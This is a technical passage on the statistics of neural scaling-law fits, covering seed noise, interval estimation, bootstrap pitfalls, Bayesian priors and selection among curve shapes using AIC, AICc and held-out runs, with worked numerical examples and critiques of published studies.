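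Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded any Pythia run whose loss on recent web text was more than 0.01 nats per byte above the median for its size. This left 6, 9, 10, 9 and 8 runs, from the smallest size to the largest. Their sample has about 4.7 bytes per token, so the threshold is about 0.047 nats per token, or 17 times the OpenEuroLLM standard deviation. If losses were normally distributed with that standard deviation, a run that far above the median would almost never occur. Part of the excess loss may come from the evaluation text, which is much newer than Pythia's training data. Excluding the runs lowered the exponent for disagreement against model size from 0.169 to 0.138.

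Training runs on poor data can fail often. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added noise to the training text, and in one group of four runs that differed only in their seed, two diverged. A run counted as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous best for at least 600 steps. On clean text, none of the 20 runs at each model size diverged, which is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 percent at any one size.

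A single standard deviation badly describes a mixture of failed and successful runs. Reporting how many runs failed and the spread in loss among the others is more informative. Researchers should fix the rule for excluding a run before anyone sees how the exclusion changes the fit.

### Why older figures are larger

The 2 percent figure from Bansal and colleagues is now dated and comes from translation models. Some older reports put the variation between seeds as high as 4 percent. On a loss of 3, that is 0.12, about 40 times the recent OpenEuroLLM figure.

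Differences in design probably explain much of the gap. Drawing a new training set changes the text as well as its order, and the quirks of a particular sample matter more when the sample is small. Bansal and colleagues expected less variation with larger datasets. A figure reported as "up to" some percentage may also be the largest difference found rather than a standard deviation. Among ten normally distributed results, the highest and lowest are typically about three standard deviations apart. A single run that never recovers from a loss spike can produce a difference of several percent.

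Training settings can also increase the variation between runs. *Straight to Zero* (2025) repeated runs of a 111-million-parameter model with five seeds and found very little variation, except at the highest constant learning rate, where the loss sometimes spiked. For a well-tuned language model on clean data, variation of 0.1 to 0.3 percent of the loss is a better starting assumption than 4 percent.

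### Benchmark scores are noisier

Some scaling laws predict scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions). In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more across these runs also varied more between the last checkpoints (saved copies of the model) of a single run, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86. On one set of science questions, a single model's accuracy varied by 1.7 percentage points across its last 30 checkpoints. When they used smaller models to predict the scores of a 13-billion-parameter model, noisier benchmarks tended to have larger prediction errors, though this correlation was weaker (R² of 0.43).

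Averaging scores over many tasks reduces the variation between seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three seeds of the same baseline had average scores between 54.0 and 54.5, while their scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, differed by up to 1.6 points. The measured benefit of the new training method on BLiMP ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 depending on the seed.

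The error bar usually reported with a score accounts only for the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned one model repeatedly and tested it on 1,000 questions. That error bar was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

### From noise in the loss to noise in the exponent

Suppose the floor E is known. Subtracting it leaves a pure power law, which is a straight line in logarithms:

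log(L − E) = log A − a log N

A small error ε in the loss changes the left side by about ε/(L − E). As a fraction of the total loss, the same error is ε/L. Subtracting the floor therefore multiplies the relative noise by

L/(L − E)

The factor is 2.5 for a loss of 3.0 and a floor of 1.8. It is about 8 for Chinchilla, using the coefficients Hoffmann and colleagues published, and 32 for the small image model in the first section, which has a loss of 3.22 and a floor of 3.12.

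The slope of the fitted line is a weighted sum of the logged losses, and runs far from the middle get the most weight. If each point has independent noise with standard deviation s, and x is log N, the standard error of the slope is

s / √(Σ(x − mean x)²)

Five runs evenly spaced over one decade of model size are 0.576 apart in natural log size, and the square root of their summed squared deviations from the mean is 1.82. If the loss is near 3.0, the floor is 1.8 and the seed standard deviation is 0.003, then the log of the loss above the floor has a standard deviation s of 0.003/1.2, or 0.0025. The standard error of the exponent is then 0.0025/1.82, or about 0.0014.

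This treats the noise as equal at every size. If the exponent is 0.35 and the middle run has a loss of 3.0, the reducible loss falls from 1.8 to 0.8 across the decade, so the largest run is more than twice as noisy on the log scale as the smallest. Allowing for that raises the standard error only to 0.0016. Estimating the floor from the same five runs raises it far more:

| Standard deviation of loss | As a share of the loss | Exponent error, known floor | Exponent error, fitted floor |
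|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.1% | 0.0014 | 0.012 |
| 0.0082 | 0.27% | 0.0038 | 0.031 |
| 0.12 | 4% | 0.055 | larger than the exponent |

So the 0.0014 applies only when the floor is already known, which is rare. A researcher who guesses that the floor is 1.7 when it is really 1.8 gets an exponent that is too low by almost 0.03, about 20 times the error from the seeds.

In their translation study, Bansal and colleagues simulated losses with 2 percent noise, refitted their law each time, and found a standard deviation of 0.02 in the exponent. The slope formula gives only 0.003 for ten datasets that double in size from 1 million to 512 million sentence pairs. But their law also has a constant for the model's limited capacity, which flattens the curve for large datasets. For a typical value of this constant in their fits, the error is about 0.0065 if the constant is known and 0.02 if it also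 has to be estimated, so most of the uncertainty in their exponent comes from fitting the bend in the curve.

### What a few repeats can show

With one seed per size, a residual of 0.01 might mean an unlucky run or a curve of the wrong shape. Repeated runs give an independent estimate of the noise, which can be compared with the residual. Ajroldi and colleagues tested two laws on a 1.7-billion-parameter model left out of the fit. The typical error was 0.0174 for the usual two-variable law and 0.0056 for the version from Videau and colleagues. If the noise estimate of 0.0027 at 50 million parameters also holds at this size, seed noise alone cannot explain the first error, while the second is only about twice the noise.

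Running only one seed per setting also affects which training settings look best. In four repeats of their sweep over learning rates and batch sizes, the best batch size switched between 32 and 64. Anyone who picks the run with the lowest loss from several nearly equivalent settings also tends to pick a lucky run. If four settings are equally good, the lowest of their four losses is on average about one standard deviation below the mean.

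A few repeats at the cheapest size cost little, but they give only a rough estimate. Five seeds leave four degrees of freedom. If the losses are normally distributed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the OpenEuroLLM seed standard deviation runs from about 0.0016 to 0.0077. This interval includes 0.0047, the value needed to separate the two curves in the four-run example, so even five repeats would not show whether those four runs can separate them. Repeats at several sizes can be pooled by averaging their variances, if the noise is similar at each size. Two seeds at each of five sizes give five degrees of freedom and some chance of noticing a trend in the noise across sizes. A later section discusses whether the money would be better spent on additional sizes.

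Refitting the law with each combination of seeds shows directly how much the choice of seed matters. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained three seeds at each of three sizes and fitted all 27 combinations. The prediction error changed little on most benchmarks, but more on StrategyQA, a reasoning benchmark. The exponents may still have varied between fits, since quite different exponents can predict almost equally well.

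Estimates of the spread from small models may also fail at larger sizes. The best learning rate and batch size change with scale, and both affect the spread. Even if the standard deviation stays the same, it becomes a larger share of the reducible loss as that loss shrinks with scale. Instability can appear only in larger models. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* found that larger models were more sensitive to noise in the training text. In *PolyPythias*, 40 runs at the four smaller sizes had no loss spikes, but two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters did.

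## How wide should the error bars be?

The right width for an error bar depends on what the interval is for. The seed variance of single runs is not enough alone to give an interval for an exponent or a forecast.

A 95 percent confidence interval for a parameter comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the whole experiment. A confidence interval for the curve does the same for the mean loss at one scale, averaged over all possible seeds. A prediction interval is for one new run at that scale, so it also has to include that run's own seed variance. If the seed standard deviation is σ, the variances add:

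(standard error for one new run)² = (standard error of the curve)² + σ²

In the four-run example, with runs at sizes 1, 2, 4 and 8, this gives:

| Relative size x | Standard error of the curve | Standard error for one new run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8σ | 1.3σ |
| 16 | 2.2σ | 2.4σ |
| 64 | 5.2σ | 5.3σ |
| 1,000 | 10.7σ | 10.7σ |

The distinction matters near the fitted runs. At x = 1,000 it hardly matters, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the curve.

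The difference between an interval for the curve and an interval for a new run matters for Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems*. They test changes to recommendation models by training at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent of full scale and extrapolating the rest of the way. Their main formula gives an interval for the curve, although they call it a prediction interval, and only an appendix adds the noise of a new run. When only the amount of training data varies, as in their language-model experiments, this spacing gives a standard error at full scale of 1.15σ for the curve and 1.52σ for a new run, which makes the second interval a third wider. They accept a change if it has a better than 90 percent chance of lowering the loss by more than 1 percent, so the extra width can reverse a close decision.

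### Standard errors from the Jacobian

The quickest method treats the predicted losses as linear functions of the parameters near the best fit:

1. Estimate the noise variance as s² = RSS/(n − p), where RSS is the sum of squared residuals, n the number of runs and p the number of parameters.
2. Compute s² (J^T J)^(-1), where J is the Jacobian. The diagonal entries are the variances of the parameters.
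3. For the curve at a target scale, put the derivatives of the predicted loss in a vector g. The variance of the curve there is s² g^T (J^T J)^(-1) g.
4. Take the square root, multiply it by a number that depends on the confidence level, and add and subtract the result.

This assumes that the formula is right, that the noise is independent, normal and equally large at every size, and that the linear approximation holds across the whole interval. That approximation is exact for a pure power law fitted in logarithms, so Chen and colleagues can use a closed formula, but it is not exact when the law includes a floor. If σ is known to be 0.005 in the four-run example, the linearised interval for the floor runs from 1.63 to 1.97, while the profile-likelihood interval runs from 1.58 to 1.94. The linearised interval is symmetric by construction, so it misses the longer tail towards low floors.

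### The cost of estimating the noise from the same runs

The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes the noise level is known. When s comes from a few residuals, it may be far too small by chance, so Student's t-distribution gives a larger multiplier. The multipliers below come from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*. The last column shows how often a supposed 95 percent interval would contain the true value if the researcher used 1.96 anyway.

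| Degrees of freedom | 95 percent multiplier | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7 | 70% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 3 | 3.2 | 86% |
| 5 | 2.6 | 89% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 92% |

Fitting three parameters to four runs leaves one degree of freedom. If the residuals happen to give s = 0.005, the 95 percent interval is 0.69 to 2.91 for the floor and −0.20 to 0.90 for the exponent. The upper limit for the floor is above all four measured losses, and a negative exponent would mean that larger models are worse. Without outside information about the noise, these four runs support almost no claim about either parameter.

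Repeated seeds help a lot. Five seeds of the smallest model give four degrees of freedom, which lowers the multiplier from 12.7 to 2.8. If those five runs also had a standard deviation of 0.005, and the noise were the same at every size, the interval for the floor would shrink to 1.56–2.04.

Profile-likelihood intervals need the same correction, because the earlier threshold of 3.84σ² applies when the noise is known. When the noise is estimated, the threshold becomes s² times the square of the t multiplier, which is 18.5s² with two degrees of freedom and 161s² with one. In the four-run example, with s = 0.005, the corrected interval includes a floor of zero, because a power law with no floor passes within 0.017 of every run.

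### Resampling the runs

The bootstrap replaces these formulas with repeated refitting. In the simplest version, the researcher draws n runs at random from the n available, with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. They fit the curve to this resample, repeat the process a thousand times or more, and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the fitted values. This doesn't require the noise to be normal or equal in size across runs, but it does assume that the runs resemble independent draws from a larger population and that a resample contains about as much information as the original set.

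That last assumption fails badly with five runs. There are 3,125 equally likely ways to draw five runs with replacement:

| Distinct runs in the resample | Share of resamples | Fitting a three-parameter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 9.8% | many curves fit exactly |
| 3 | 48.0% | usually one curve fits exactly |
| 4 | 38.4% | one degree of freedom |
| 5 | 3.8% | the original five runs |

At most three distinct runs appear in 57.8 percent of resamples, which either leaves the curve undetermined or leaves no data for estimating the error. The software usually returns an answer anyway, but it may depend on the starting point or the parameter limits. A third of resamples also omit the largest run, which usually constrains the extrapolation most. The resulting interval can be much too wide or much too narrow, and its width is a poor measure of the noise in the runs.

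Some studies resample in ways that change the meaning of the interval. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) refitted its law to 100 random subsets, each with 90 percent of the observations and no repeats, and took the narrow spread as a sign of stable estimates. But subsets that large share most of their data, so the fits vary little from one to the next. In the simplest case, an average of independent observations, the spread between such subsets is about a third of the true standard error, so intervals of this kind should be roughly three times as wide. The study describes its protocol as similar to that of Hoffmann and colleagues, whose interval was also too narrow, as a later section explains.

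Runs can also share errors. If the learning rate is poorly chosen for one compute budget, every run at that budget may have a slightly high loss. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) allowed for this in a study of looped language models, which pass text through the same layers several times. It grouped its 116 runs into 24 combinations of compute budget and architecture, then resampled whole groups. The parameter for the value of a repeated pass was 0.46, with a 95 percent interval from 0.41 to 0.53. Separate fits to the low-budget and high-budget runs gave 0.44 and 0.49, which is some evidence that the value does not drift with scale within that range.

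### Resampling residuals and simulating from the fit

A researcher can instead keep every size in the data by resampling residuals. They add randomly chosen residuals to the fitted curve and refit. In a variant called the wild bootstrap, they leave each residual with its own run but flip its sign at random, which allows for noise that differs between sizes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* uses this variant with 4,000 resamples for some of its fits. With five runs, though, only 32 sign patterns are possible.

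Residuals are also smaller than the noise that produced them, because fitting pulls the curve towards the runs. Their mean square is about (n − p)/n times the noise variance. With five runs and three parameters, the intervals are typically 37 percent too narrow unless the researcher rescales the residuals. The problem is worst at the ends of the range. In the four-run example, the standard deviation of the residual is 0.17σ for the smallest run and 0.28σ for the largest, so flipping the signs of these residuals barely changes the values of the two runs that most influence the extrapolation.

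The method is reasonable with more runs. *M3* (2026), a study of a model for financial-market data, applied it to 20 runs covering five model sizes and four amounts of training data. The exponent for model size was 0.379 (95 percent interval 0.259 to 0.510), and the floor was 5.37 (95 percent interval 4.97 to 5.56). The exponent's interval is wide even with 15 degrees of freedom. *M3* cautions that its intervals depend on the assumed formula and leave out run-to-run variation, because each setting had only one run. The residuals do contain that variation, but separating it from errors in the formula would require repeated runs.

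The remaining option is to simulate from the fit. The researcher adds random noise with a chosen standard deviation to the fitted losses, refits, and repeats. Bansal and colleagues did this with 2 percent noise. The noise level can be estimated from repeated seeds and can vary with size, so the method still works with four or five runs. However, it assumes that the formula and the noise level are exactly right. If the noise level is estimated with two degrees of freedom, the interval will be too narrow, because it effectively uses a multiplier of 1.96 instead of 4.3.

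### Two published sets of intervals

In *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026) trained language models on simulated hardware that makes arithmetic errors. They fitted a separate scaling law at each of 17 error rates, using about 100 runs per fit, and got 95 percent intervals by resampling the runs 1,500 times. They describe these intervals as conservative. They chose the grid of sizes deliberately, so a resample that drops the largest models adds uncertainty that the real experiment doesn't have.

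This effect is probably small for McCourt and colleagues. In the design they describe, four runs at each error rate used the largest architecture, and a resample omits all four less than 2 percent of the time. Their treatment of the floor matters more, and it makes the intervals too narrow rather than too wide. Their runs could not identify the floor, so they fixed it at 1.55 in every fit and every resample. They report that using 1.85 instead mainly changes the main exponent for model size, so the interval for that exponent leaves out what may be its largest source of uncertainty.

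In *Are Scaling Laws of Universal MLIPs Universal?*, Keane, Onwuli and colleagues (2026) used the linearised method instead. They studied models that predict the energies of materials and the forces between atoms, and fitted three parameters to eight training-set sizes. They worked with the logarithms of the parameters to keep the parameters positive, and drew 1,000 sets of these logarithms from a normal distribution with the estimated covariance. With five degrees of freedom, a t-distribution would have made the intervals about 31 percent wider on the logarithmic scale.

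The intervals for the fitted floors have a more serious problem. For one architecture with randomly sampled training data, the fitted floor is 1.55 × 10^-12, and the upper end of its 95 percent interval is 1.56 × 10^-12. For the same architecture's errors in predicting stress, with the data sampled another way, the floor is 0.478 and the interval runs from 3 × 10^-13 to 1.1 × 10^12. The runs barely constrain the floor in either case, even though the first interval looks extremely precise.

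When a floor is close to zero, changing its logarithm has almost no effect on the predictions, so the variance of that logarithm should be enormous. Keane and colleagues inverted J^T J with a pseudoinverse, which assigns zero variance to any direction it treats as having no effect. That probably explains the tiny intervals. They do warn against drawing strong conclusions from the floors, which could collapse to nearly zero depending on how they weighted the runs. The exponents typically moved by only 1 to 2 percent. But where the floor has collapsed, the exponent's interval is effectively the one for a power law with no floor. For randomly sampled data it runs from 0.200 to 0.227, which is much too narrow if the true floor is above zero.

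### What a prior contributes

A Bayesian fit starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the parameters chosen before seeing the runs. Multiplying the prior by the probability of the observed losses given the parameters, then rescaling so the total is 1, gives the updated distribution, called the posterior. A computer draws many parameter sets from the posterior, and the middle 95 percent of each parameter's drawn values is its 95 percent interval. Each draw also gives a forecast. Adding random seed noise to each forecast and taking the middle 95 percent gives a prediction interval.

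Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) is the usual way to draw samples from the posterior. It moves through parameter space, spending more time where the posterior is high. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) used it to fit scaling laws to 138 runs, with the standard check that several independent chains agree before accepting the result. MCMC handles curved and lopsided posteriors without linear approximations, but it still assumes a formula for the curve and a distribution for the noise.

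Using Bayesian methods doesn't by itself make an interval narrower. Chen and colleagues point out that the Bayesian and classical intervals for their law are identical when there is no prior information, so with few runs, any extra precision has to come from the prior.

The four-run example shows how much that can be. An earlier section reported exponents for data between about 0.3 and 0.6 in the Chinchilla runs, with a mean of 0.41. A normal prior with mean 0.41 and standard deviation 0.08 puts about 90 percent of its weight in that range. Combining it with the four runs, under the linear approximation and with known noise, gives:

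| Seed standard deviation | Exponent from the runs alone | Exponent with the prior | Weight on the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.35 ± 0.043 | 0.36 ± 0.038 | 78% |
| 0.02 | 0.35 ± 0.17 | 0.40 ± 0.073 | 18% |

The ± figures are standard deviations. In the first row, the prior adds a little information, provided that the earlier runs resemble the new ones. In the second row, the result is almost the prior itself, and a reader who saw only "0.40 ± 0.073" might think that the runs had measured the exponent. Refitting with the prior's standard deviation doubled reveals the difference, because the first uncertainty rises only from 0.038 to 0.041, while the second rises from 0.073 to 0.117.

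A prior can also cover the shape of the curve. In *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 1.6 million synthetic curves and used it to extrapolate real ones. Some of the synthetic curves fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent. On 16 real curves with this pattern, the method's average log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability density a forecast gave to the true value) was 2.57, compared with −10.84 for MCMC with a power law plus a floor. The power law scored so low because its error bars were narrow and missed the true values.

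Much of this comes from the prior. If the observed part of a curve ends while the error is rising, the network predicts that the error will eventually fall, because it did in every such curve in the training set. This is useful if real curves behave that way, but the observed points don't show that the error will fall. Lee and colleagues also excluded from the prior curves that fall at first and later turn upward without warning, because they considered these too hard to predict. They report one real curve on which the method fails for this reason. Adding rising segments to the prior also slightly worsened forecasts for language tasks, where the curves are simpler.

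### How far apart independent replications land

The methods above all estimate uncertainty from one research group's runs. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data*, the July 2026 benchmark of 1,648 curve fits, measured some of that uncertainty directly. Its author gave 127 graduate students the same written protocol and three of 18 datasets each. The students trained standard models, such as boosted trees and support vector machines, on increasing fractions of the data, and the author fitted a curve to each set of results. All the students used the same random seed, so identical code would have given identical exponents. The differences came from choices the protocol left open, such as how to encode categories or fill in missing values, and from mistakes.

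The benchmark measures spread as the standard deviation of the exponent across students, divided by its mean. This averaged 0.144 over the 71 combinations of dataset and model type that at least five students had covered, or 0.131 when weighted by size. The benchmark reports 0.164 when it excludes the 13 combinations in which every student's runs gave the same exponent. That is probably a weighted average too, because removing 13 zeros from 71 values would raise the plain average to 0.176.

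The differences are spread very unevenly around the 14 percent average. In 36 of the 71 combinations, the difference was below 5 percent. In 10, it was at least 30 percent, mainly because of bugs, according to the benchmark. A careful replication would therefore typically differ by much less than 14 percent, with a small chance of being far off.

The benchmark recommends that single groups report intervals wide enough to include this 14 percent. It also recommends a gap of at least about 15 percent before claiming that one model's exponent is larger than another's. That minimum is too low if two groups estimate the exponents independently. The difference between two such exponents has a standard deviation of about 20 percent, so 95 percent confidence requires a gap of about 40 percent. A single group that uses the same code for both models makes many of the same choices for each, so it can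 detect smaller gaps. These percentages come from small models on tables of at most 53,940 rows and may not apply to language models. But language-model studies also leave many choices to the researcher, and the variation from those choices adds to seed variance.

### What the intervals leave out

An interval describes uncertainty only within the assumed formula. In the tabular benchmark, the estimated exponent for boosted trees is 0.555 when all 18 datasets share one, with a 95 percent interval from 0.532 to 0.579. But the benchmark's model comparison strongly favours a separate exponent for each dataset, and the middle half of the individual fits runs from 0.348 to 0.724. More data would narrow the interval for the shared exponent without making that exponent a good description of any one dataset. Chen and colleagues also found that their smallest language model, with half a billion parameters,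 stopped following a power law when they added film genres to its input.

Uneven tuning can bias a fit while leaving the residuals small. Suppose the four runs have no seed noise, but the largest has a loss 0.01 too high because nobody retuned its learning rate. The fitted floor rises from 1.80 to about 1.90 and the exponent from 0.35 to about 0.40, yet every residual is still 0.002 or less. The predicted loss at x = 1,000 rises from the true value of 1.889 to about 1.957. An interval based on those residuals and the multiplier 1.96 runs from about 1.91 to 2.01, which misses the true value. Using the t multiplier of 12.7 would give an interval that covers it, but only because the interval would be so wide. Extra runs would not fix the problem if tuning gets steadily worse with size.

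Intervals for forecasting accuracy can account for even fewer sources of uncertainty. *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation* (2026) reports intervals for its average error on held-out runs, computed by resampling only those runs while keeping the fitted laws fixed. The paper acknowledges that these intervals leave out uncertainty from both the seeds and the fit.

The optimizer also adds variation. Kricheli and colleagues refitted each law 30 times to the same data, changing only the random starting points of the search, and measured how much the accuracy on held-out runs varied. Along a sloppy direction, different searches can stop far apart. An interval from a single search omits this variation. Bootstrap refits may also miss it if each one starts from the original solution, as in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, because the search may stay near that solution. That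 study also discards refits that fail, which can narrow the interval further if the failures come from the resamples that constrain the curve least.

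## How can one choose between curve shapes with so few points?

The error bars in the previous section were all calculated by assuming the formula is correct, but with only a handful of runs, the choice of formula is often the larger source of uncertainty. In the four-run example, a pure power law forecasts a loss of 1.41 at x = 1,000, while a power law with a floor forecasts 1.89.

### The candidates

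| Shape | Formula | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | A x^(-a) | 2 |
| Power law with floor | E + A x^(-a) | 3 |
| Sigmoid, with u = ln x | low + (high − low)/(1 + e^(-s(u − m))) | 4 |
| Broken power law, one break | E + A x^(-a) (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(-bf) | 6 |
| Two-variable law | E + A/N^α + B/D^β | 5 |
| Coupled two-variable law | E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^q | 6 |

A broken power law changes its exponent from a to a + b around the size d, and f sets how gradual the change is. It can get steeper with scale, which a power law with a floor cannot do. A sigmoid flattens at both ends, so it suits benchmark accuracy, which starts near the level of guessing and cannot exceed 100 percent. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses both shapes as baselines for predicting accuracy from loss.

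The last two rows differ in whether model size and data interact. In the standard two-variable law, a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. The coupled law, from Videau and colleagues, drops that assumption and reduces to the standard law when q = 1.

### Why a good fit says so little

R-squared is the share of the variation in loss that a curve accounts for. In the four-run example, where the true law has a floor of 1.8, even bad curves score close to 1:

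| Curve fitted to x = 1, 2, 4, 8 | R-squared | Largest miss | Forecast at x = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure power law | 0.994 | 0.017 | 1.41 |
| Floor of 1.595 | 0.9994 | 0.005 | 1.78 |
| True law | 1 | 0 | 1.89 |

The loss falls by 0.517 across the four runs, so any smooth curve that follows the fall accounts for nearly all the variation. Larger sets of runs have the same problem. The standard two-variable law had an R-squared of 0.995 on the Farseer runs that Videau and colleagues analysed, yet it was off by several percent at the corners of the grid, where a small model is trained on a lot of data or a large one on little.

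A straight line on log axes is weak evidence for the same reason. The true law's slope on those axes falls from 0.125 at x = 1 to 0.074 at x = 8, but a line still fits the four points with an R-squared of 0.994. The residuals form a U, with the outer two runs above the line and the middle two below. Even if the line were correct, random noise would produce this pattern in about one in five sets of four runs.

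### AIC, BIC and the small-sample correction

A curve with more parameters nearly always fits the runs more closely, so a fair comparison has to charge for them. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) both do this. For a least-squares fit to n runs with a sum of squared residuals RSS:

AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + k ln n

A lower AIC or BIC is better. Here k is the number of estimated quantities, including the noise variance, so it is 3 for a pure power law and 4 for a power law with a floor. AIC is designed to favor formulas that predict new data well, while BIC approximates how probable each formula is given the runs. With seven or fewer runs, ln n is below 2, so BIC penalizes each extra parameter less than AIC does, despite its reputation for being stricter.

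AIC is too generous when n is small, and the usual remedy is an extra penalty:

AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

With six runs, this adds 12 to the AIC of the pure power law and 40 to that of the law with a floor. The ordinary penalty for the extra parameter adds another 2 to the difference, so the floor is preferred only if it lowers n ln(RSS) by more than 30. That requires the squared error to fall by a factor of more than e^(30/6), or about 148. The next table gives the required factor for other numbers of runs. For comparison, the last column gives the factor at which an F-test that treats the floor as an extra term in a linear regression would reject the pure power law at the 5 percent level.

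| Runs | AIC | BIC | AICc | 5 percent test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.4 | undefined | 10.3 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 148 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 7.4 | 2.9 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

With five runs, n − k − 1 is zero for the law with a floor, so the correction is undefined, as it is for the five-run image-classification fits by Prato and colleagues in the first section. With four runs, the formula gives −40, a large bonus for the law with a floor, and software that doesn't check for this will report strong support for that law.

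### Is AICc too harsh, or can the runs not decide?

With six runs, plain AIC is too lenient. If the true law had no floor, choosing by AIC would still add one about 36 percent of the time. Choosing by AICc would add one only about once in 4,000 times, which is far stricter than usual standards.

That strictness can lead to the wrong answer. Suppose the example had six runs, at x = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with a seed standard deviation of 0.005. The best pure power law misses by up to 0.042, about eight times the noise, and adding the floor typically cuts the squared error about 80-fold. The F-test would easily reject the pure power law, but AICc would still choose the pure power law about two times in three.

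AICc uses the same residuals to estimate the noise and to score the curve. When a fit leaves few residual degrees of freedom, the curve can pass almost exactly through the runs by luck, which makes the noise look close to zero and the likelihood enormous. The correction compensates for the average size of this error, which becomes infinite when only two residual degrees of freedom remain.

If repeated seeds have already measured the noise σ, most of the difficulty goes away. The criterion becomes

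AIC = RSS/σ² + 2p

where p counts only the curve's own parameters, and no small-sample correction is needed. In the original four-run example with σ = 0.005, the pure power law scores about 39 and the law with a floor about 6, so even four runs settle the matter. With σ = 0.02, the scores are 6.2 and 6.0 and the runs really can't decide.

With six to eight runs, AICc penalizes extra parameters more than it needs to, and with four or five, the residuals alone contain almost no information about the curve's shape. An undefined or inconclusive AICc doesn't justify choosing the simpler curve either. A pure power law assumes a loss floor of exactly zero, which is a strong claim about text, and that assumption produces the forecast of 1.41.

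In *Broken neural scaling laws in materials science*, Großmann, Grunert and Runge (2026) trained networks to predict how metals respond to light. With seven points per curve, they used AICc to compare four shapes: a pure power law, a power law with a floor, and two broken power laws. For loss against the amount of training data, a three-parameter broken law had the lowest AICc. Its exponent is between 0.15 and 0.18 before the break and about 0.4 after it, and the break falls between roughly 27,000 and 52,000 materials.

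The paper leaves the noise variance out of k, the number of fitted parameters in AIC. By that count, a three-parameter curve has to cut the squared error 2.7-fold to beat the pure power law. Including the variance raises the requirement to 7.4-fold. (The AIC formula as printed would also favor a larger squared error, which is presumably a misprint.) The omission doesn't affect the choice between the broken law and the law with a floor, since both have three parameters and the closer fit wins. The curve does steepen, which counts against a floor, but the steeper exponent is fitted to only the two or three of the seven dataset sizes that lie above the break.

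A wider range of scales can help more than a better selection criterion. *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery* (2026) compared shapes on 213 short growth curves. The curves came from toy programs that discover rules, not from training runs, but the difficulty is the same. No shape ranked first on a majority of them. A stretched exponential ranked first on 49 percent by AIC and 41 percent by BIC, and a power law on 16 and 22 percent. On the five curves that ran for at least 200 steps, a saturating power law ranked first every time.

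### Leave one out, or leave out the largest?

Cross-validation compares curve shapes without counting their parameters. The researcher fits each curve to some of the runs and measures its error on the others. In leave-one-out validation, the researcher repeats this for every run, leaving out only that run each time.

Leaving out one run at a time mostly tests interpolation, because most of the omitted runs have neighbours on both sides, whereas scaling laws are used to predict larger runs. In the four-run example without noise, the pure power law misses an omitted middle run by about 0.02 and the largest run, when that is omitted, by 0.044. Omitting the largest run is closer to how the curve will be used. *Practical Scaling Laws* therefore compares formulas by holding out roughly the most expensive tenth of the runs. It also refits each pair of formulas to 200 resamples of the remaining runs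 and counts how often each formula has the smaller error, to check whether a win depends on a few particular runs.

With so few runs, holding out the largest makes the choice of formula depend on one noisy result. When the largest of the four runs is held out, a power law with a floor passes exactly through the other three and carries their noise into the forecast. Its typical error is about 3.6σ. With σ = 0.005 that is 0.018, well below the pure power law's 0.045. With σ = 0.02 it is 0.07 against 0.06, so the pure power law tends to have the smaller error even though it is the wrong formula. The final fit should include the held-out run, because that run constrains the extrapolation most. The error on that run is no longer a fair estimate of how well the chosen formula forecasts, since the run was used to choose it.

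Everett and Qiu (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis*, show how far these tests can disagree. They compared seven formulas on 76 losses from four optimizers, three model sizes and training lengths from 1 to 256 times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The table covers four of the five formulas that fitted well. The coupled law comes from Videau and colleagues, and the additive law has a data term that depends on tokens per parameter. Each law has two versions, one where the optimizers share an exponent for model size and one where each optimizer has its own. Errors are in thousandths of a unit of loss.

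| Formula | AICc | Error on fitted runs | Error on a held-out training length | Error on a held-out model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupled, shared exponent | −822.8 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 59 |
| Additive, shared exponent | −821.8 | 3.3 | 5.4 | 36 |
| Coupled, separate exponents | −819.9 | 3.1 | 5.9 | 184 |
| Additive, separate exponents | −818.2 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 14 |

The formula with the best AICc is four times worse at predicting an unseen model size than the formula with the worst AICc in the table. The formula with the smallest error on the fitted runs is the worst at predicting an unseen size. With only three sizes, removing one leaves two, too few to determine how the loss depends on size.

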